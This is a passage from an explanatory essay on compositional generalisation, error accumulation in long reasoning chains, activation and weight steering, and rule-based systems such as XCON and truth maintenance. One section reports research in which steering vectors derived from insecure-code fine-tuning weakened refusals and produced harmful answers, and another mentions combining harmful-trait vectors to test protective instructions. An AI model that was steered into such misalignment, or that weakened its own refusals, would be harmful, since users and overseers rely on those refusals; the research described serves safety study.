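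Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the architecture. In each round, they shuffled which word meant which action, showed a small transformer some examples, and asked it to interpret a new command. Memorising meanings did not help, so the network had to learn how to combine words whose meanings it had only just met. Its error on the "jump" test was 0.22 per cent, against 99.27 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training, but its error on the long commands was 100 per cent. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the items are new. They present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument, though a defender of that argument could point out that the ability came from the training and not from the network's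 architecture.

The same year, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported similar tests on large language models. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training solutions included every intermediate step. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

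### What the training has to cover

Newer controlled studies test which kinds of training produce compositional generalisation. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) find in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that more data and larger models are enough for a standard network to generalise this way, provided that the training examples sufficiently cover the space of tasks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) emphasise the need for such coverage in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. The image models they tested lost between 27 and 95 per cent of their accuracy on combinations absent from training. More examples of the same combinations did not fix this, but a wider variety helped.

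The models that generalised well had nearly linear activations, with separate concepts at right angles. Such activations allow the same arithmetic as the vectors for "king" and "queen":

red cube = red sphere + blue cube − blue sphere

A network trained on the three combinations on the right can already represent the one on the left. Uselis and colleagues show that with this structure, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough for perfect generalisation. This somewhat supports Millidge's hope that linearity is useful, but Uselis and colleagues found the linear structure only when training was diverse.

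A robot can learn a set of tasks without practising all of them. Three choices with four options each make 64 possible tasks, but 16 well-chosen tasks can include every pair of options from different choices. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained a robot on 16 of 64 tasks, chosen to cover these pairs. Its success rate was 78.2 per cent on the tasks it had not practised, compared with 78.6 per cent across all 64 tasks after training on all of them.

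For language models, practising single steps is a poor substitute for practising chains of steps. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. One copy practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions count from zero. Another copy practised sequences, such as making that insertion, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training used problems of length 5 to 10, and the tests went up to length 30.

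The copy trained on single operations got better at those but barely improved at sequences, while the copy trained on sequences improved at both. The difference was greatest when a calculation split into branches that the model later had to combine. Both copies were almost perfect at the single steps of that task, but the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task. Even after training on sequences, accuracy on the branching task dropped sharply with length, and tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill improved only modestly.

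He and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound. Let ε be the model's average error on single steps as they occur in training. Let C be the largest ratio between how often a situation comes up in a correctly executed chain, counting all its steps, and how likely it is in a training example. Then

probability that the chain fails ≤ C · ε

Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and a chain has 30 steps. If situations occur in the same proportions in training as in the chain, C is 30, and the chain fails at most 3 per cent of the time. If one situation is ten times rarer in training than in the chain, C is 300, and the bound on failure rises to 30 per cent. If the chain meets a situation that never occurs in single-step training, such as a choice between two branches that are both ready, C has no finite value, and even perfect accuracy on single steps guarantees nothing about the chain. A proof about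 a program's step avoids this problem because it covers all inputs of the specified kind, however rare.

Practice on short chains carries over to somewhat longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, trained models on these pairs, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent when trained on unjoined problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could then solve games with more numbers, and games that needed expressions of shapes they had not seen in training. They remained weak at expressions with most of the nesting on the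 right, perhaps because a model that writes from left to right must choose the first number before working out the rest.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates new procedures or only selects and improves existing ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles of two to five steps, then rewarded it for correct answers to puzzles of six to nine. Some puzzles are easier to work forwards and others backwards. Models that had been shown both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95 per cent accuracy. Models that had been shown only the forward method stalled at around 60 per cent and never produced the backward one. However, a paper by He and colleagues cites work by Yuan and others in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to nest functions inside each other. Both results come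 from artificial tasks, and neither settles the question for models with far broader training.

### Ninety-nine per cent per step

A network may have learned every step and how to pass results along, but still make occasional errors. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no error is repaired, a chain of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. At 99 per cent per step, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that models that generate text one word at a time are doomed.

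Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round. The longest chain that succeeds with probability *s* has about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps, so tiny improvements in *p* pay off enormously once *p* is high:

| Reliability per step | All of 100 steps succeed | Longest chain at 50% | Longest chain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
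| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The 37 per cent figure depends heavily on errors at different steps being independent. The average would still be 99 per cent per step if one run in a hundred went wrong at every step and the rest were perfect, but then 99 per cent of runs would succeed. The average would also be the same if every run had exactly one error, and then no run would succeed.

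Sinha and colleagues tested how errors are distributed in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but when answering without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, kept a correct total through 15 turns in less than half of its runs.

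Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on, so the error rate wasn't constant and the errors weren't independent. The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When the researchers edited the history to contain more wrong answers, models became more likely to get turn 100 wrong, including larger ones. But Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting old turns from the history helped the other models. Earlier mistakes can therefore make later ones more likely, but this isn't inherent to neural networks.

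Repairing errors along the way also improves the chance of success. Suppose a check after each step catches 90 per cent of errors, never rejects a correct result, and makes the model try again when it finds an error. The error rate per step then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the chance of getting through 100 steps correctly rises from 37 per cent to about 90. Such a check is hard to find. In the running-total experiments, asking models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem, and a majority vote over several attempts brought only small gains, presumably because the attempts often shared the same errors. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that accuracy drops quickly over long sequences of simple steps, and argues that models need to break such tasks into parts to stay stable.

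An external check on a model's results can help more than a large improvement to the model. If a computer can recognise a correct final result, a model that succeeds 37 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Software tests provide roughly this kind of check, but medical decisions usually lack one because nobody finds out in time which attempt was right.

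### How long a task can models complete?

With written reasoning, the models of 2025 could do much longer sums in one go than the early results suggested. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could total while being right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models without written reasoning failed beyond about six. By the formula, GPT-5 was 99.99 per cent accurate per step and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95 per cent, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Adding up a list is also easier than most chains of steps, because a model can sum parts of it separately. Sinha and colleagues warn that success here is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

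The research organisation METR tests models on software tasks, which are closer to real work, and records how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite its early finding that the length of these tasks doubled every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026 the newest model it had tested reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its task set unreliable beyond that length. According to the formula, steady exponential growth in task length requires only shrinking improvements in the reliability of each step.

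A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If the formula held, the 50 per cent length would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80 per cent length for every model, as in the table above. A larger ratio suggests that tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. For example, if half of the tasks have steps at 99 per cent reliability and half at 99.9, the model completes half of all tasks at 180 steps but 80 per cent of them only up to 44 steps, a ratio of about 4. Errors that become more frequent as a task goes on reduce the ratio, to about 1.8 if the chance of an error rises in proportion to the steps already taken.

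The formula also implies that both lengths should double at the same pace. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent length at 4.2 months, compared with 89 days for the 50 per cent length. If both estimates are right, the length of task that models finish half the time is growing faster than the length they finish reliably. But the estimates come from different organisations and dates, and METR has since lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, so this is only weak evidence.

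### When the network writes a program

A model with access to an interpreter, the software that runs programs, does not have to keep the running total itself. It can write this:

```
total = 0
for word in words:
    total = total + value[word]
```

The interpreter chains the steps exactly, whether the list has ten words or ten million, so the probability of a correct total is the probability that the model wrote a correct program. If that is 95 per cent, it stays 95 per cent for a list of any length. A model that worked out the total itself, with 99.99 per cent accuracy per step, would be right only 37 per cent of the time after 10,000 words.

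The program itself may still be wrong. If the model had written `for word in set(words):`, the program would count each different word only once. With a dictionary of 100 words, a random list of five contains no repetition about 90 per cent of the time, so a short test would probably pass. A list of 101 words must contain a repetition, and the total will almost always be wrong. Running the program again gives the same wrong answer, so repeated attempts help only if the model writes a new program each time. However, reading three lines of code is easier than checking 10,000 additions, and a machine-checked proof can rule out such errors if someone has stated precisely what the program should do.

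Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested the limits of this division of labour in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that determines the model's input and carries out its commands. In their main harness, a long text stays outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts up the text, sends pieces to fresh copies of the model, and combines their answers. Each copy gets a short task similar to those in training, even when the whole task is far longer than any of them.

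They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the network often did better on the short versions during training, but the gains carried over poorly to the long ones. With the main harness, performance on the short and long versions rose together. A simpler harness that only ran the model's code also generalised well on tasks that code can solve completely, such as following links through a large graph. It did worse than the main harness at labelling many passages by their meaning, because no one knows how to write code for that.

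The copies work in parallel, so their errors do not build on one another. If 1,000 labels are each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all are right is practically zero, but only about ten will be wrong. Ten wrong labels rarely change which label is the most common, but even one can give the wrong answer to whether any passage mentions an allergy.

Zhang and colleagues also found the wrong-program problem in practice. In another harness, the model learned habits such as having its copies read a fixed portion of the data. This could earn a reward on the short versions, but it left most of the text unread on the long ones.

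Sinha and colleagues note that many reasoning steps are too fuzzy to turn into code, so a network still has to do them. For example, a network might read a doctor's note about Ana and write the fact `cleared(ana).` for the hospital program. If the network has misread the note, the interpreter will apply the admission rule correctly to a false fact, and the program will send Ana home.

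## Controlling a behaviour by degrees or by rule

If the hospital program wrongly sends Ana home, somebody has to change either the network that misread the doctor's note or the rules that acted on it. How easy that is depends on what "control" means, because the answers to these four questions can differ for the same system:

1. Can one change the behaviour at all?
2. Can one change it by a chosen amount?
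3. Does other behaviour stay the same?
4. Can one tell the result before making the change?

The admission neuron does well on most of them because it is small. Suppose the hospital wants to admit 60 per cent of uncleared patients at 39 °C instead of 73 per cent. A probability of 60 per cent needs a score of about 0.4, and these patients currently score 1, so changing the constant from −3 to −3.6 gives the intended result. Anyone can calculate this beforehand. But because of interference, the same change lowers the probability from 27 to 17 per cent at 38 °C and from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent at 42 °C.

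The plain admission rules always treat identical patients alike, so they cannot admit 60 per cent of a group of identical patients. However, adding a condition to the admission rule changes the outcome only for patients who fail that condition, and a reader can work out who they are. All of this is less simple in large networks and large rule bases.

### Computing a steering vector

Developers can alter a network's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights, by adding a steering vector to its activations. They usually compute the vector from contrasting examples. To control flattery, for instance, they write prompts that bring out flattery and others that suppress it, run the model on both sets, and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average activation for the flattering set minus the average for the other set.

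Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that tracks flattery and one that tracks the length of the answer. Two flattering answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two blunt answers give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the steering vector *v* is (3, 0). The software then replaces every activation *h* at that layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α is the strength. A negative α makes the model blunter.

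The subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. If the flattering answers had also been longer, with activations (3, 3) and (5, 5), the vector would have been (3, 2), and steering towards flattery would also have lengthened the answers.

The method needs little data and no retraining. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) computed each behaviour's vector from 200 examples, using five prompts of each kind and 20 questions. Setting α to zero restores the model's original behaviour.

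### Steering through the weights

The same contrast works as arithmetic on weights. In contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, developers fine-tune two copies of a model, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite. They then subtract one weight change from the other:

*w* = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of *w* to the model's weights should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting a multiple should weaken it. Reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would involve training one copy of the model on answers that agree with users' mistaken claims and the other on answers that correct them.

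Task negation, by contrast, subtracts a single task vector. Suppose one weight controls agreement and another controls length, and all the training answers are short. Sycophantic fine-tuning changes the two weights by (2, −3), and the opposite fine-tuning changes them by (−1, −3). Negating the sycophantic change gives (−2, 3), which reduces agreement but also makes answers longer. The difference between the two changes is (3, 0), so subtracting it reduces agreement without affecting length.

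Computing *w* takes two rounds of fine-tuning, and *w* also captures any other difference between the two sets of answers. In a large network, no weight controls only agreement, so changing the weights can still interfere with other behaviours. The experiments that follow steer activations, so their figures do not apply to weight steering.

### Which behaviours respond, and how evenly

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusing harmful requests, and tested them on the open-weight models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, only 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour.

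*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two open-weight models. In one of them, the traits that responded most to steering included hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination. For some other traits, steering made no difference or lowered the score. The scores are averages over all the layers tested, so they understate the effect on any trait that responds at only one layer.

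Undesirable traits may look easy to steer partly because well-trained models rarely show them, so their scores have more room to rise. A trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, and *PERSONA* (2026) reports such a ceiling for dependability. But it also reports that self-interest barely responded even to strong steering, which it attributes to safety training, so a low starting score does not guarantee a large effect.

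A steering vector that works on average can still fail on particular inputs. In earlier research on Llama 2-7B-Chat with two-choice questions, steering had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis, examines the same model on 36 sets of such questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. According to the thesis, steering is more reliable when the differences between contrasting examples point in the same direction.

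Adding a steering vector can have the reverse of its intended effect on some questions. Suppose that for three questions, the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it is (3, 0), (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The steering vector is the average of these differences, (1, 0). Its inner product with the second difference is −2, so adding the vector on the second question moves the activation away from the behaviour.

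The thesis also finds that steering works better when the activations with and without the behaviour are well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no such relation across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlation between separation and steering performance was −0.045. But they measured separation by the gap between the two averages, while the thesis also accounted for the spread within each set. Two sets with a gap of 10 overlap heavily if each varies by 20, while two sets with a gap of only 2 barely overlap if each varies by 0.5.

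As for the amount of change, Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the target trait became stronger at first and then weaker. The coherence of the answers and their relevance to the question fell all the way. An automatic judge, GPT-4.1, gave these average scores out of 100 for how well the answers showed each kind of behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
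|---|---|---|
| personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| types of person, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but cannot supply facts, such as details of Curie's life. This explanation fits the table but not all of their results. When they tested different steering strengths, types of person reached higher peaks than personality traits did.

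Steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and scored about half as high for relevance. Those averages cover all trials, so they probably include steering strengths that no developer would choose. Steering can be much smoother within a narrower range. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths in which each vector still produced normal text. Within that range, they report nearly linear control of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, with negligible effects on fluency.

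A developer has to find that range separately for each trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) concludes that no single strength suits all the traits it tested. One trait, risk calibration, did not respond properly to steering, although a linear probe could read it as accurately as it read a trait that did respond.

Instructions in the prompt can also override a steering vector, as explicit personality descriptions consistently did in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). If a company sells a steered assistant, a customer may therefore undo the steering by asking for a different personality.

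### Perpendicular vectors that still interfere

To measure side effects, Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts. A separate language model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The prompts ranged from coding requests to angry complaints, because a side effect on sympathy, for example, can appear only where sympathy is called for.

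Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, a third to a half of those tested. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or terser, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation, but about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed it.

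A language model produced the scores, and a second model gave very similar ones. But blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours. The study is strong evidence that steering changes many measurable properties of the text, but weaker evidence that readers would describe the changes in the same way.

Making the steering vectors perpendicular, so that adding one doesn't move the activation along another, helps less than one would expect. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) combines perpendicular vectors with limits on their strength, and reports that some interference remains. Its example is a model that should be warm without being sycophantic. Hardly any of the training examples had activations high on warmth and low on sycophancy, so the data contained little information about how to separate the two.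 In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the vectors for five personality traits to be fully perpendicular reduced their overlap but made steering much less effective.

Perpendicular steering vectors can interfere with each other because later layers may respond to combinations of directions. Suppose steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), and steering towards admitting uncertainty adds the perpendicular vector (0, 1). If thoroughness in later layers equals the first number minus the second, and admission of uncertainty equals their sum, then adding (1, 0) raises both behaviours by 1. Adding (0, 1) raises admission of uncertainty by 1 but lowers thoroughness by 1.

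Ong and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-3-4B. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. No measure of similarity between the two vectors could have predicted this, because similarity is the same in both directions. The best of five such measures accounted for at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. A developer who checks only that a new vector is nearly perpendicular to the model's "refusal" direction therefore learns little about whether the vector will weaken refusals.

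Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector usually changes behaviour little. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so with the vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment had negligible effects in a Llama and a Qwen model. Most directions apparently have little influence on the later layers. Many different vectors can therefore produce the same behaviour, so a vector that works may not be the one that the network uses for the trait.

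Adding several vectors at once also risks making a model's answers incoherent. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) combined eight harmful traits in one assistant to test protective instructions against it. In the three models used, which had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, even single vectors at a strength of 2 had led to incoherent answers. Chia, Wong and Pan therefore kept only the part of each vector that lay along the main directions in which the model's activations normally vary. With strengths of 1 or 1.5, this let them combine the traits and still get coherent text.

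### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects from ordinary text, without steering the model. They first trained a linear probe *r*ⱼ to read each behaviour *j* from the activations at a later layer. Next they fitted a matrix *W* that estimates the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

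predicted effect = ⟨*Wv*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ⟩

In the thoroughness example, *W* changes nothing and the probes are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the formula gives the two opposite effects. It can do this because it distinguishes the vector for causing a behaviour from the vector for detecting it.

For the largest tenth of predicted side effects, the forecasts got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts needed at most about 2,000 ordinary answers, while measuring all the side effects in one model took 128,000 steered answers.

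Ranking side effects from the most positive to the most negative was harder. Predicted and measured rankings correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with about 0.8 to 0.9 between two halves of the measured data. A developer can use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but they cannot replace the tests, because the predicted direction was wrong for roughly one in four effects even among those predicted to be largest.

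### A vector taken from bad code

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can do the same. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences in their activations. Then they added three times that difference to the original models. The table gives the percentage of requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, that received a coherent harmful answer:

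| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Vectors from models fine-tuned on *secure* code caused no comparable increase, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The recorded requests contained nothing harmful, and a developer who knew only that the vector came from programming requests would have no reason to expect it to weaken refusals of other kinds of request.

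The researchers conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from, but their comparison is uneven because the steered models received three times the average change that fine-tuning had caused. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B that varied the strength, adding the average change at its original size gave 0.3 per cent harmful answers, compared with 19.8 per cent for the fine-tuned model. StrongREJECT consists of direct requests for harmful help, so the result shows that steering weakened refusals on many topics. This is a narrower effect than the hostile answers to open-ended questions that first made emergent misalignment known.

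In the test with different strengths, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at strength 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to 12.8 per cent at 3 and 0 at 5. Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would have missed this rise. At strength 5 the model's average coherence score was 4 out of 100, and only four of 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the zero does not mean that the model had become safe again.

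### Changing one line of a rule base

A programmer who edits a rule knows exactly what changed in the text, but may not know what will change in the conclusions. Suppose the hospital's departments have written these rules:

```
fever(X)    :- temperature(X, T), T >= 38.0.
admit(X)    :- fever(X), not cleared(X).
isolate(X)  :- fever(X), abroad(X).
visitors(X) :- patient(X), not fever(X).
```

Suppose someone raises the fever threshold from 38.0 to 38.5 to reduce admissions. Eva has a temperature of 38.2, has just returned from abroad and has no clearance. Before the edit, the program admits and isolates her and allows no visitors. After the edit, it neither admits nor isolates her, and it allows visitors. The half-degree change to one rule reverses all three decisions. The decision about visitors becomes more permissive because it depends on fever through `not`.

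Anyone can read from the rules that the damage affects only patients with temperatures between 38.0 and 38.5, and only conclusions that depend on `fever`. If another rule prints wristbands from patients' names, this edit cannot change the wristbands. The main exception is an edit that leaves a program without any stable model, since that removes every conclusion.

Making the hospital's letters 20 per cent warmer is much harder than changing a threshold, because none of these rules covers warmth. Defining warmth in facts and conditions would take far longer than collecting 200 examples for a steering vector.

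### Six thousand rules at Digital Equipment

The best-known record of a large rule base under constant change comes from XCON, also called R1, a program used at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose components from a long list, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program corrects an order where necessary and draws diagrams of how the components fit together. The program's rules act on a shared store of facts, so each rule can change the conditions that other rules depend on.

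According to Polit's inside account in *R1 And Beyond*, DEC received XCON from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 with about 750 rules. The people who took over its maintenance were mostly engineers without expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit gives no sum for maintenance but says it is probably the largest cost of such a system. DEC later set up a training programme, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, largely to avoid repeating this experience.

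After seven years, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to write XCON's successor in it. Because DEC was still writing the successor, the paper could only assess how much easier it might be to maintain, not whether the redesign worked.

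Much of this work would have been necessary even without rules. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the system's product knowledge changed each year, and a neural network would have needed the new facts too. If Bas and Novak are right that steering cannot add knowledge, it would have been a poor way to supply them. But Wright also says that the most serious drawback of the rule-based approach is the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid.

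One reason for the difficulty, according to Yen, Juang and MacGregor in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, is that rules in large systems usually lack a clear specification of their purpose. In the hospital program, `T >= 38.0` may be there to limit infections, save beds or satisfy an insurer. A programmer who can follow every derivation still has to know the rule's purpose before deciding whether a changed conclusion is a mistake. Yen and colleagues propose separating a rule's purpose from the details of how the rule achieves it.

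XCON may not be typical, because few rule-based systems were in use long enough to have such problems. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal's program turned astronomers' observing proposals into data for scheduling. Their 1987 paper, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describes it as one of very few expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

### Truth maintenance

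A computer can keep track of some of these consequences itself. In a truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, the program stores a justification with every conclusion. Each justification has a list of statements that must be present and a list of statements that must be absent. With the original threshold, Eva's justifications are:

| Conclusion | Must be present | Must be absent |
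|---|---|---|
| `fever(eva)` | her reading of 38.2 | – |
| `admit(eva)` | `fever(eva)` | `cleared(eva)` |
| `isolate(eva)` | `fever(eva)`, `abroad(eva)` | – |
| `visitors(eva)` | `patient(eva)` | `fever(eva)` |

Suppose a nurse discovers that the thermometer was faulty and deletes the reading. The system finds the justifications that use the reading and withdraws `fever(eva)`. It then updates the three conclusions that depend on `fever(eva)`, withdrawing `admit(eva)` and `isolate(eva)` and adding `visitors(eva)`. It doesn't need to recalculate anything about other patients. If a second thermometer had also shown a fever, `fever(eva)` would have had another justification and all the conclusions would have stayed the same.

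The system also has to reject conclusions that support only each other, as when two hospitals each base their clearance on the other's. Doyle's system therefore requires a chain of support that starts from something other than those conclusions.

In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a version that records, for each conclusion, every set of assumptions sufficient to derive it. The entry for `isolate(eva)` would contain one set of two assumptions, that the thermometer works and that the travel record is correct. A user can then find out what would follow if either were false, without rerunning the rules. The method can require a lot of computation, since 20 assumptions have more than a million possible combinations.

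Truth maintenance shows the consequences of an edit for the cases already in the system. To predict the consequences for next week's patients, a programmer has to study the rules or try out test cases. Truth maintenance also won't flag visitors for Eva as a bad idea unless somebody has written a rule against them.

### How far networks are easier to adjust

The argument for conclusion 1, that networks are easier to adjust by degrees, starts from the fact that one can average the weights of two networks. Activation steering needs only one network, so it would work even if no two networks could be averaged. The best evidence for the conclusion therefore comes from steering experiments and depends little on the argument's premises.

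Those experiments support it for behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily define. With a few hundred examples, a developer can create a setting for warmth or formality, a kind of control that XCON's engineers did not have. Within a tested range, the average response changes roughly in proportion to the setting.

The adjustment is much less dependable when individual cases matter, because the average can rise while some answers move the other way. Side effects are also harder to trace. Ong and colleagues had to generate about 128,000 answers to find out what depends on what in a single model, and their result holds for the 96 prompts and the range of strengths they used. A truth maintenance system reads this information from its stored justifications, but only for links that the rules express.

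If a rule contains a number, adjusting that number can be more precise than steering a network. If the hospital wants 5 per cent fewer admissions, staff can run the rules on last year's records with different thresholds, pick the one that comes closest, and list every patient whose treatment would have changed. Someone who steers a network towards caution can make a similar list from the same records, but has no rule from which to work out what will happen to a patient unlike those on the list.

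## What justifies trust in an output

Three things can justify trust in an output: a derivation that someone can check, the system's measured accuracy, and an explanation of how the output arose. Suppose a hospital's system admits a patient, Eva. A derivation leads step by step from her temperature and the hospital's rules to the admission. The system's record might show that doctors agreed with 98 per cent of its past admissions. An explanation identifies what caused this decision and might reveal that the system responded to the letterhead on her referral rather than to her fever.

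In a logic program, the derivation is also the explanation, because the program reached its conclusion by following those steps. In other cases, a derivation can be valid without explaining how the answer was reached. If a student guesses the answer to a sum and then proves it, the proof doesn't explain the guess. A neural network that reads X-rays can have an excellent record of accuracy with no derivation or explanation.

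### What a derivation leaves open

A derivation proves that the conclusion is true if the premises are. Eva's admission depends on three premises: the thermometer reading is right, the list of clearances is complete, and the admission rule suits a patient like her. If she had just run up six flights of stairs, the rule might not fit her case, although every step of the derivation would still be valid.

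If the premises are false with probabilities *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, then

probability that the conclusion is true ≥ 1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ)

whether or not the errors are connected. With error rates of 2, 3 and 5 per cent, the conclusion is at least 90 per cent likely to be true. The derivation supplies none of these percentages. It does show a doubter which premises to investigate, and someone can check each of them separately.

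Measuring a system's error rate requires no access to its rules or weights. If a system makes no mistakes on *n* test cases drawn at random from the cases it will meet, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Making no mistakes on 3,000 patients therefore supports an error rate below about 0.1 per cent. It provides very little evidence about patients unlike those tested, and it doesn't show which future patients the system will get wrong.

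### Lenat and Marcus on Cyc

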